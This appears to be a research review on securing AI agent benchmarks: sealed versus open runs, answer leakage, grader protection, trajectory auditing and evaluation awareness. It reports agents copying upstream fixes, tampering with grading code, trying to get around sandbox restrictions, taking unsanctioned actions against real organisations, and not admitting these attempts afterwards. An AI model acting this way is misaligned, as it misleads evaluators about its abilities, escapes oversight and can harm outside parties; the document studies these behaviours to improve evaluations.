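SplitBench, the system of Houlamy and colleagues, separates running a test from judging it. One of its tasks asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. Grading goes like this:

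1. SplitBench takes the files that the agent changed in the project folder and copies them onto a fresh image with no network.
2. A trusted program outside the container, the Oracle, sends in the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` without the expected result.
3. A helper program in the container runs the agent's code on the expression and returns whatever comes out.
4. The Oracle compares the output with "ace" and decides whether the test passed.

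Even if the agent's code takes over the whole container, it won't find "ace" there. The code sees the test's input but can't send it anywhere, and SplitBench destroys the container afterwards. The agent also gets no result back, so it can't reconstruct the answers from feedback.

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert 202 existing tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming jobs. The conversion worked for 180, at a median cost of about $10. Most of the others either set a speed target or needed something that a set of files can't represent, such as a running service. SplitBench gave the same result as the original graders on 98.7% of attempts, so the conversion hardly affects ordinary scores.

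They also report that the original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks, while SplitBench accepted none. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because they admitted a converted task only after SplitBench had rejected the attacks written for it. In a later test, which is better evidence, agents that could read all the grading code but not the expected answers tried to pass without doing the work. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the rest exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most got through because the original tests were too weak, and a grader that checks only outputs accepts a shortcut if it produces the same correct outputs as a real solution.

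### Four combinations of protection

Evaluators introduced most of these controls several at a time, so it is hard to tell what each one did. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) varied two of them separately. Its agents edited programs that train machine-learning models to predict credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of sentences. An agent could cheat by changing the code that computes the score or by having the training program read the test data.

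One protection computes the score with a clean copy of the grading code outside the agent's workspace. The other denies the training program access to the test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attacker that always tried both kinds of cheating, and ordinary agents with instructions to improve the score. They used two small models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, with 120 attacks and 240 ordinary runs per model in each condition. The results were the same for both models:

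| Protection | Attacker changed the score | Attacker read the test data | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean grading code only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker's results follow almost directly from the design, since each protection blocks exactly one of the two scripted attacks. They still show clearly that protecting the grader doesn't stop an attacker from using leaked labels, and that an attacker who can't see the labels can still rewrite the grader.

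The ordinary runs are harder to interpret. Agents tampered with the grading code in half of them and never tried to read the test data. The tampering rate was 50% for both models, and each of two agent designs accounted for half the runs, so one design may have tampered nearly every time and the other almost never. The absence of leaks is weak evidence about current agents, because TinyLlama and this Qwen model are far less capable than the models that searched version histories and websites in other studies. Atinafu and Cohen also acknowledge that their logging can miss files opened by a separate program.

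The protections also added computing time. With a control agent that changed nothing, using both added about 2% to the median run. With ordinary agents, the conditions with clean grading code took 25% to 31% longer, partly because those agents triggered more evaluations and each one needed the extra checks. Blocking the test data alone added only a few percent. Evaluators estimating computing time should use the larger figures, since real agents do make changes.

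### Fixes the model already knows

None of these controls removes what a model learned in training. Under the locked protocol, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the weakest of the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved 87.2%. The public projects and their fixes are older than the models, so although the agents didn't download the fixes during the run, some may have remembered them.

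Cuadron and Gupta tried to measure this for their own benchmark. They showed each model the first 40% of a piece of a developer's patch and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the remainder almost word for word in 19.2% of cases. The rate was below 2% for the models from OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot.

Opus 5.5 could also continue other old code from the same projects 13.8% of the time, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance. The model therefore seems to know these projects in general, with no clear sign that it was trained on the benchmark itself. Its completion rate was 4.6 percentage points lower on chains from the projects it could recite than on the others, but the 95% interval runs from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher, so it could still have an advantage of several points on those projects. Newer tasks would be a better test, but only one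 of the benchmark's 4,404 distinct requests is more recent than the earliest training cutoff that Cuadron and Gupta compared.

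## Finding leaks in trajectories and measuring their effect on scores

Evaluators can rarely be sure they have closed every route to an answer, so they also look for leaks after the run. Reading the trajectories can show that an agent retrieved an answer, but not whether it would have passed without one. To find out, evaluators run the same tasks twice, once with the suspected channels available (the open run) and once with them closed (the sealed run). The drop in score from the open run to the sealed run is called the score gap.

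The two methods can give very different figures for the same model. In Cursor's 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, yet closing the channels lowered its score by only 14 points.

### CAISI's search through old runs

CAISI had too many old trajectories for people to read, so it used language models for the first pass. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how three reviewer models each receive the trajectory, the score and details of the intended solution, such as the gold patch. They also receive a rubric listing that benchmark's known kinds of cheating, with examples, and a category for anything else. Each reviewer cites the messages that support its verdict and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every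 case of successful cheating.

Reviewers who see the gold patch can recognise copying more easily, but they may also wrongly flag short fixes, where matching lines are weak evidence of copying.

CAISI published these results in late 2025:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
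| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Only the web searches and the newer code versions are label leaks, and the rest is grader gaming. Hamin and Edelman present all four rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

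The successful lookups came from two models. CAISI found three by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench, and two by o3 on the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks it ran. The SWE-bench rate for o3 alone is therefore 0.4%. The figure in the table is lower because it also averages in models with no successful lookups, and adding more such models would lower it further.

Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model guessed at a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

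The 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified now looks very low. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven recent models on the same benchmark. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the upstream fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. CAISI counted only runs that passed because of the lookup, but that narrower count can hardly explain a difference of several hundredfold. Newer models probably look for the fix far more often.

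An earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can update a project's documentation, had a similar problem. In 31% of runs, the agent retrieved the public code change that the task came from, although the benchmark's developers had disguised the projects' identities. In another 6%, the agent copied from the trajectories of other agents that had worked on the same machine.

### HackDetect's audit of 15 benchmarks

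Shao and colleagues built an auditing tool called HackDetect to apply their three-step test to finished runs. A program first picks out events that might matter, such as reading a protected file. A language model, by default GPT-5.5, then judges one event at a time. It can open the run's saved files but can't execute anything. To call a score misleading, it must cite evidence of the exposure, the agent's use of it and the credit the grader gave. HackDetect rejects a verdict if the cited file or line doesn't exist.

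On a small sample from MLS-Bench, HackDetect's results matched all 21 human labels. The sample included runs in which the agent had read a hidden file but not used it, and HackDetect correctly did not flag them.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results:

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a misleading score | Only suspicious runs audited? |
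|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | No |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Yes |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | No |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 | No |

For five benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so we can't use the percentages from those audits to estimate how common misleading scores are across all runs. If the other runs were clean, the true rates would be much lower.

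The 67.0% for Frontier Science is a share of successful runs, not of all attempts. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 together made 960 attempts, and the audit covers the 494 that passed, so about a third of all attempts both passed and received a misleading score. The two models had similar rates, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi. GPT-5.5 was also the default judge and may have judged its own runs, but this probably made little difference because the rates are close.

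To measure HackDetect's accuracy, people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs. The agent had copied from the source paper in 38 of them, and HackDetect flagged 29 of those, a recall of 0.76. It also flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had derived the answer itself, so 29 of its 31 alarms were correct, a precision of 0.94. In the other three runs, the agent had used no tools and apparently remembered the answer. HackDetect flagged none of these, since it detects only leaks that occur during the run.

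These errors suggest that 67.0% is too low. If the labelled runs are typical, about 21 of the 331 flagged runs contained no copying, and about 67 of the 163 unflagged runs did. The true share of successful runs with copying would then be about 76%. With only 53 labelled runs, this estimate could easily be off by ten points.

### How far to trust an automated reviewer

A reviewer that works well on one benchmark may work badly on another. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, gave the same instructions to two reviewer models and compared their verdicts with those of people. One of the flaws they looked for was access to the answer, a broad category that includes memorised answers and task descriptions that reveal too much:

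| Reviewer | Real cases found | Other runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| A flag from either model | 75% | 20% |

Most runs contained no such access, so only 39% of GPT-5.4's alarms were correct, even though its error rate was moderate. The people who checked the reviewers' verdicts could see those verdicts while deciding, which may have made the reviewers seem more accurate than they were.

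On CVE-Bench, the reviewers flagged almost every run, probably because breaking into a server involves looking for information that its owner wants to hide. They did better on CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published results. One task asked for the labels of two lines in the final plot. The agent was supposed to run the whole analysis, but it read the labels in the plotting program instead. Mohl and colleagues confirmed that many CORE-Bench tasks expose their answers like this.

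Another confirmed case of copying was in a Django task from SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 4.6 found the developers' later commit in the version history, and its patch repeated their code and explanatory comments. The matching comments are good evidence of copying because an engineer who wrote the same fix independently would be unlikely to explain it in the same words.

Accuracy can also fall as runs get longer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of three language models that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The models recognised 84% to 88% of the real successes in the shortest third of the trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A reviewer looking for leaks could have the same weakness, which would matter a good deal because agents tend to look for answers when a task is hard and the run is getting long.

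A reviewer that misses many cases can still help rule out a high leakage rate if it reads enough runs. Let r be the share of runs with a leak and s the share of leaks that the reviewer finds. The chance that it finds nothing in n runs is

(1 − r·s)ⁿ.

Mohl and colleagues assume a reviewer that finds half the leaks. If 5% of runs contained a leak, this reviewer would have less than a 5% chance of finding none in 120 runs. Ruling out a leak rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 600 runs. The calculation assumes that leaks occur independently, so an evaluator whose runs all come from a few tasks would need more runs.

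### What the models admitted

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models try to cheat in its cybersecurity tasks. A language model read each trajectory, including the agent's written reasoning where AISI had access to it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs:

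| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance can move a rate near 12% by about three points in either direction. The order of the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

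These figures count attempts whether or not they worked, and they include attacks on systems outside the task as well as searches for the answer, so they are not leakage rates. AISI reviews trajectories by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. The OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, with GPT-5.6 Sol the most likely to search for solutions. The Claude models more often tried to get around the sandbox's restrictions.

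AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time.

The written reasoning was not much more helpful. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides at each step whether to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A missing explanation doesn't show that a model meant to conceal something. But a reviewer that searched only for admissions in the reasoning would miss most of Opus 4.7's attempts, so it is better to check the tool calls.

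AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. This suggests that evaluators should measure cheating attempts for each model rather than predict them from its general ability.

### Cursor's open and sealed runs

Jain used both methods. For trajectory review, he had a language model read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, which allows the most reasoning, without showing it which runs had passed. The review found that the agent had looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and taken it from the version history in 9%. Among the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain doesn't report how often the model's judgments matched those of human reviewers, so the error in these figures is unknown.

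For the comparison, he reran the models in a stricter harness. It replaced the version history with a single commit and blocked network access except to a list of package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain compared 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including these:

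| Model and setting | Open | Sealed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The gaps change the ranking. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 in the open runs and last in the sealed runs. Opus 4.8 at its low setting scored higher than Opus 4.6 Max in the open runs but lower in the sealed runs.

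Cursor sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how these models compare. The study doesn't look like an attempt to favor Cursor's own model, because that model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. But Cursor also maintains CursorBench, a benchmark built from private code, and recommends testing on private code rather than public projects, so it has some interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable.

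Other studies of the same benchmarks found quite different amounts of copying. In HackDetect, Shao and colleagues confirmed a misleading score in only 14 of 130 suspicious SWE-Bench Pro runs, although they also used Opus 4.8 by default. They require evidence that the shortcut affected the credited result, but a copied fix that passes should usually meet that requirement, so their agents probably worked under different conditions, such as more limited web access.

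The size of the gap also varies between studies. When *Claw-SWE-Bench* removed later commits from SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. In Jain's study, the same model lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points on that benchmark, depending on its reasoning setting, even though his harness also restricted web access. The two studies used different scaffolds and prompts, and Jain found that his agents tried to retrieve answers more often when he told them to keep working without stopping. A score gap measured for a model in one set-up therefore shouldn't be carried over to another.

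### Why agents copy more than they gain

The share of copied solutions can be much larger than the score gap because an agent may copy the answer to a task that it could have solved alone. Jain's figures for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro show how this works. Out of every 100 tasks in the open run:

- The agent solved 87.
- It retrieved the fix in 55 of those 87, which is 63%.
- It solved the other 32 without retrieving the fix.

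In the sealed run, it solved 73. If those included the same 32 and none of the 13 it had failed before, it also solved 41 of the 55 tasks for which it had previously copied the fix. Only the other 14 would then have depended on copying, and they would account for the whole gap.

If sealing changes nothing else, the loss in score is calculated as it is for leaks through web search, by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the loss on those tasks. Here that is 55% × 14/55, or 14%. About three quarters of the copied solutions added nothing to the score. Dan and colleagues found a similar result when they blocked GitHub, as their model again solved 68% of the tasks whose solutions it had copied.

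A weaker agent could copy just as often and gain much more. Suppose it also solves 87 tasks in the open run and copies the answers to 55 of them, but can solve only 20 of those 55 by itself. Its sealed score would be 52, and its gap would be 35 points instead of 14. Composer 2.5's larger gap could therefore mean that it copied more than Opus 4.8 or that it needed the copied answers more. Jain gives no retrieval share for Composer 2.5, so we can't tell which.

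Marking every copied solution as a failure would have given Opus 4.8 a score of about 32%, far below the 73.0% it scored without access to the fixes.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses an even stricter rule for some agents. It marks a successful run as failed if the trajectory contains either of two common commands for reading version history, even if the agent used the command only to find out why someone wrote a function. The rule is easy to apply and discourages agents from retrieving answers, but it can make an agent that didn't cheat look less capable.

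Shao and colleagues report much larger gaps, from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are consistent with Cursor's results because Shao and colleagues measured selected cases in which a shortcut had worked, such as full marks for an empty submission. Cursor measured the effect on whole benchmarks, including all the tasks for which the agent copied nothing.

### From a score gap to a leak

An agent that never copied answers may still score lower in the sealed run because it was unlucky the second time, lost access to something useful, or received different instructions.

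#### Ordinary variation between runs

Liu and Han measured how much results vary when the same models are run more than once in the same scaffolds on the same tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 13% of the results typically changed between pass and fail. They also cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 points.

The number of tasks limits how small a score difference an evaluator can reliably detect. Liu and Han estimate that, with 445 tasks, an experiment like theirs would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, it would miss a difference of a dozen points about half the time. They were comparing scaffolds, but the same limit applies when comparing open and sealed runs.

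By this standard, the 14-point drop for Opus 4.8 on 731 tasks is clearly more than chance, while the smaller gaps on the 300 Multilingual tasks could individually be chance. But all 18 combinations in Jain's comparison scored lower in the sealed runs. The combinations shared models and tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments, but chance alone should have raised at least a few of the scores.

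It also helps to count changes in both directions, because the two overall scores don't show them. In the SWE-Bench Pro Verified comparison, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Closing a leak shouldn't help an agent solve a task, so the 15 new passes give a rough idea of ordinary variation.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from a different kind of programming. In its 72 tasks, agents write the rules of video games, and 23 of the tasks use larger existing projects. The researchers ran five combinations of model and scaffold on those 23 tasks, with the network open and with it closed. Four of the five retrieved the original source code and scored higher with the network open. In the trajectories the researchers inspected by hand, the agents had directly reused the retrieved code.

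Each of the 23 tasks is worth more than four points. Repeated runs on the full set of 72 had a standard deviation of about four points, and scores on only 23 should vary more. If closing the network had no effect, all four scores would still be higher in the open runs about one time in sixteen. The evidence of direct copying makes chance a less convincing explanation, but we can't tell from it how many points the copying added.

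Che and colleagues also gave the agents slightly different instructions in the sealed runs, telling them that there was no internet access and that they should use only the files provided. This saves time on failed connections, but it means that the comparison changes the agent's instructions as well as its access. An evaluator could avoid this by telling the agents in both runs to use only the files provided, although some would ignore the instruction in the open run.

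#### Help that was never a leak

Closing a channel that leaks answers can also remove ordinary help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* acknowledges that some bug reports contain links or images that an agent can't open without web access. If the bug is shown in a screenshot, the agent may fail because it is missing part of the question. Cursor's strict harness removed all earlier commits, including those the original developers could have consulted.

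Opus 4.6 lost no more than a point under the strict harness, which supports this explanation. Its score should have fallen further if the harness had broken many tasks or removed essential information. Opus 4.8 may have relied more on legitimate web pages than Opus 4.6 did, so losing them could account for some of its 14-point drop. But the trajectory review found Opus 4.8 copying fixes in more than half of its runs, so losing access to documentation is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

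A sealed run can also be harder for an agent that expects to find an answer. In Gui's experiment, most models looked for fixes even though none were available. Such searches take time away from the repair, so the sealed score may understate what the agent could do if it started the repair immediately. The gap between the sealed and unsealed scores would then overstate how much the leaked answers added.

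#### Answers that remain in the sealed run

The gap between unsealed and sealed scores can understate the effect of leaks if agents still have access to answers in the sealed runs. Cursor's strict harness still allowed connections to package registries, which agents in CAISI's tests and the AuraForge audit had used to get answers. Jain describes the network restriction as a best-effort control, and any answers that agents still found through the registries would have raised the sealed scores.

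Evaluators should therefore read trajectories from the sealed runs too, as *Code Isn't Memory* did when it found agents reading relevant older commits. Sealing also doesn't block answers that the scaffold supplies, as in the leaderboard entries the Meerkat audit found.

Sealing the test doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training. In the example above, Opus 4.8 solved 41 of the 55 tasks again without the web, but it may have remembered some of those fixes. The score gap doesn't measure the effect of memorisation because the model has the same memory in both runs. The 73% therefore measures what Opus 4.8 can do without looking up the answer during the test, and the model may do worse on unfamiliar bugs.

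Trajectory reviewers disagree on how to treat such cases. Gui counts recall as honest work. Mohl and colleagues describe a hacking task in which the agent used a secret key that appeared nowhere in its instructions or tool results. It had apparently recalled the key from public material. Both reviewer models detected this, but neither they nor the person who checked the run could determine whether it was a leak or fair use of background knowledge.

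#### Combining the two methods

An evaluator can test the explanation more directly by using the trajectories to sort the solved tasks by whether the agent retrieved the fix. In the 100-task example, the agent retrieved the fix for 55 solved tasks and solved another 32 without it. If copying caused the gap, most of the tasks the agent no longer solves in the sealed run should be among the 55. If the agent also fails many of the 32, something besides access to the fix has changed.

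Both groups contain only tasks that the agent solved the first time, and it would probably fail a few of them by chance on any second attempt. A second open run, with the fixes still available, shows how many. Suppose the agent solves 52 of the 55 tasks again in that run, but only 41 in the sealed run. Chance then explains about 3 of the 14 losses on these tasks, and losing access to the fixes explains about 11.

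## What restrictions cost in realism

A sealed run measures how well an agent works when it can't look up the answer. The obvious objection is that nobody works like that. The argument has four steps:

1. People who repair software search the web, read version histories and install packages.
2. Skill with these tools is part of what buyers and safety testers want to know about.
3. A sealed test leaves that skill out.
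4. A sealed score therefore understates how well the agent would do in real use.

### Replies to the argument

Opening the network gives an agent the tools that the original developers had, but it also lets the agent find the finished fix. The Django developers who received the report about `authenticate()` could read manuals, search for similar bugs and study old commits. Nobody had yet written the two lines that fixed the bug, but an agent that attempts the same task years later can download them.

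Real work does include problems that someone else has already solved. But in a benchmark built from old bugs, every problem has a published solution. Suppose an agent solves 85% of such tasks when it can reach the fixes, and 70% when it has the web without the fixes. A company where a fifth of the bugs have a fix that the agent could find should expect about

0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 70% = 73%.

The open score is then 12 points too high as a forecast, and the other is 3 points too low. If four fifths of the company's bugs had such fixes, the forecast would be 82% and the open score would be closer. Evaluators rarely know this share, which is a good reason not to call either score the realistic one.

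*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tests an agent on programming languages its model hardly knows, so the agent must learn them from the official documentation. The paper reports that the agent often ran out of permitted steps before reaching a solution when it lacked tools for querying the documentation directly. A buyer should want to know how well an agent learns from documentation. A run on old bugs with the web and version history open measures this badly, because an agent that copies one GitHub page gets the same score as one that reads the manual well. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave both open because they test how an agent uses the resources around a codebase. He asks evaluators to decide this in advance and to describe the set-up when they report the score.

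The third step depends on how crude the restrictions are. An evaluator can close the routes to the fix and still supply the right manual, the packages and the earlier commits. The agent may still lack some useful material, such as the pages and images that some bug reports link to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* still bans web retrieval, because its developers judged the risk of leaks greater than the value of the lost context.

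*DoGBench* makes the same choice for agents that update software documentation. Its developers accept that internet access can be valuable in this work, but leaks were a serious problem in an earlier version, where agents retrieved the source change in 31% of runs.

Even if sealing removes useful help, a sealed score is not a guaranteed minimum, so the conclusion in the fourth step is too strong. The score can still be too high because the model may remember the fix or because the benchmark's bug reports are clearer than most real ones.

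### What ordinary company restrictions cost

An open sandbox isn't necessarily the realistic one either, since many companies restrict what programs on their computers can do. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how such restrictions affect agents. They ran twelve models, each in a fixed scaffold, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels:

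- *Control*: the agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable disk.
- *Non-root*: the agent has an ordinary user account, and everything else stays open.
- *High*: the agent can reach only a fixed list of 205 web domains, can write only to a few folders, and can't gain any further privileges.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary error messages. The restrictions did not apply to the harness when it set up and graded the tasks.

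All twelve models solved fewer tasks at the high level than in the control runs, and all cost more to run. These five show the range:

| Model | Control | Non-root | High | Change in cost, control to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
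| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points (7.1) and Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most (18.3). Two models in the table did slightly better at the high level than at the middle one, probably by chance.

Averaged over all twelve models, success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 59.4% when network and disk restrictions were added. Most of the loss can therefore occur with the network fully open. Network limits on their own might still have lowered success by more than two points, because agents may have already failed some of the affected tasks for lack of administrator rights.

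Part of the loss also came from tasks that no agent could complete. Davidovich and colleagues checked which tasks remained possible at the high level. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote new ones for another 32. The remaining seven were impossible, mostly because the instructions required writing to a protected folder. Without those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

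The graders also failed some working solutions. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. At the high level they built it in their own workspace, but the grader checked only the usual system location and failed every attempt. After the researchers widened the check, 80.6% passed. The table uses the original graders' scores, so it slightly overstates the losses.

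On the 82 possible tasks, agents rarely gave up early. Most of the extra failures came from running out of time, and most of the rest from wrong solutions. The agents spent much of the extra effort on workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of programs they couldn't install. For one task that the researchers ran 100 times at each of two levels, success stayed at 84% while the median cost nearly tripled. An evaluator who keeps the old time limit in a restricted run may therefore mistake a slower agent for a less capable one.

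The permitted domains include GitHub and the public registry of Python packages, so an agent working on the Django bug could still fetch the fix. These figures therefore don't measure the effect of sealing a bug-repair benchmark. A sealed harness can also avoid much of the loss. If the answers are outside the sandbox and the network filter can't be changed from inside it, there is little reason to take away the agent's administrator rights. Replaying the reference solutions under the planned restrictions would also reveal many problems before any agent runs. In this study, 83.5% of the extra failures on possible tasks came from the 32 tasks whose original solutions had stopped working.

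### Two kinds of error in safety decisions

When an evaluation tests a dangerous ability, a leaked answer can make the model look more dangerous than it is. An agent that copies a flag from a walkthrough hasn't shown that it can break into a system nobody has written about, and its developer might restrict it unnecessarily. A missing tool causes the opposite error. If the sandbox lacks a standard program that any attacker would download, the agent may fail a test it would pass in real life, and the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

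A score that is too low usually seems worse than one that is too high, because the harm falls on people outside the evaluation. This is a reason to give the agent the tools an attacker would have, but not to leave the flag online, since real targets don't publish their secrets in walkthroughs. An inflated score is more dangerous when people rely on the agent's ability for protection, such as when a company uses it to find holes in its own software before attackers do.

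AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access in its simulated-network cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to measure the most a model can do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one such evaluation took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

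The argument from realism leaves out harm to people outside the evaluation, which scores don't measure. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also building finer network controls, meant to keep these tests realistic, and monitoring that can block an action during the run. One possible control is to supply the usual security tools from a local copy. The agent could then use the same tools as an attacker without contacting anyone, but the test would no longer measure how well it finds new tools.

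Sometimes a developer would make the same decision whether the evaluation was open or sealed. If the developer adds safeguards once a model solves half of a set of tasks, a model that scores 30% sealed and 40% open doesn't trigger them either way. With scores of 45% sealed and 60% open, only the open result triggers them, and someone has to find out whether the extra successes came from leaked answers or from tools that an attacker would also have.

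### Whether sealing reveals the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. A sealed sandbox might arouse it with oddities such as a project that has ten years of code but a single commit, or a package registry that stops in 2019. A blocked website is a weaker clue, since company networks block websites too.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate a model's suspicion that it is being tested into suspicion caused by the environment and suspicion caused by the task. They collected records of AISI staff using the coding tool Claude Code, then repeated the same tasks in a simulation in which another model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. Three Claude models compared pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and picked the one more likely to come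 from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than guessing.

In a study by Souly and colleagues, models recognized tests more easily when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research, which is not what most users ask for. When it could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of the scenarios, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These models seem to have relied more on the unusual task than on its surroundings to recognize a test. But the study simulated the tools' responses, so its results don't show how an agent reacts to a sandbox with a closed network.

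*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found broadly similar results. Models rarely remarked that the environment was simulated, although the camera images weren't photorealistic. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, they suspected a test in 19% of runs where they gave a single reply and 6% of runs where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and 39% of runs where it didn't. If suspicion caused the difference, such tests would underestimate unsafe behaviour in real use. But the difference could instead arise because an obvious hazard makes a model both more suspicious and more careful.

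Neither study varied network access alone, so neither shows whether sealing the environment makes agents more suspicious. Open environments contain clues too. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp with the whole web available, and an agent that finds its bug marked as fixed years ago has good reason to think someone is testing it. A live connection also doesn't ensure that an agent believes its surroundings are real. AISI still can't say to what extent the agents in its July evaluation believed they were in a fictional scenario. A direct test would run the same tasks in open and sealed environments, with identical instructions, and compare how often the agents mention being tested.

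### Compromises between open and sealed

Evaluators have several ways to keep some of the realism without leaving the answers within reach:

| Compromise | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written tasks | Normal tools and the live web | Public checking and a cheap supply of tasks |
| Questions about recent events | The live web, with little help from memory | Its advantage, as the questions age |
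| A frozen document collection | Searches that anyone can repeat | The size and constant change of the web |
| Filtered live search | Most of the live web | Some honest pages, while unlisted copies get through |
| Open and sealed scores together | Both measurements | Time and money for a second set of runs |

*Private tasks* give up the least realism. Jain prefers them because agents can use their tools as they would in real work. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test, so a company that sells coding agents is asking customers to trust its own benchmark. Evaluators also need to block some of the agent's access if the finished fix is on the company's code host.

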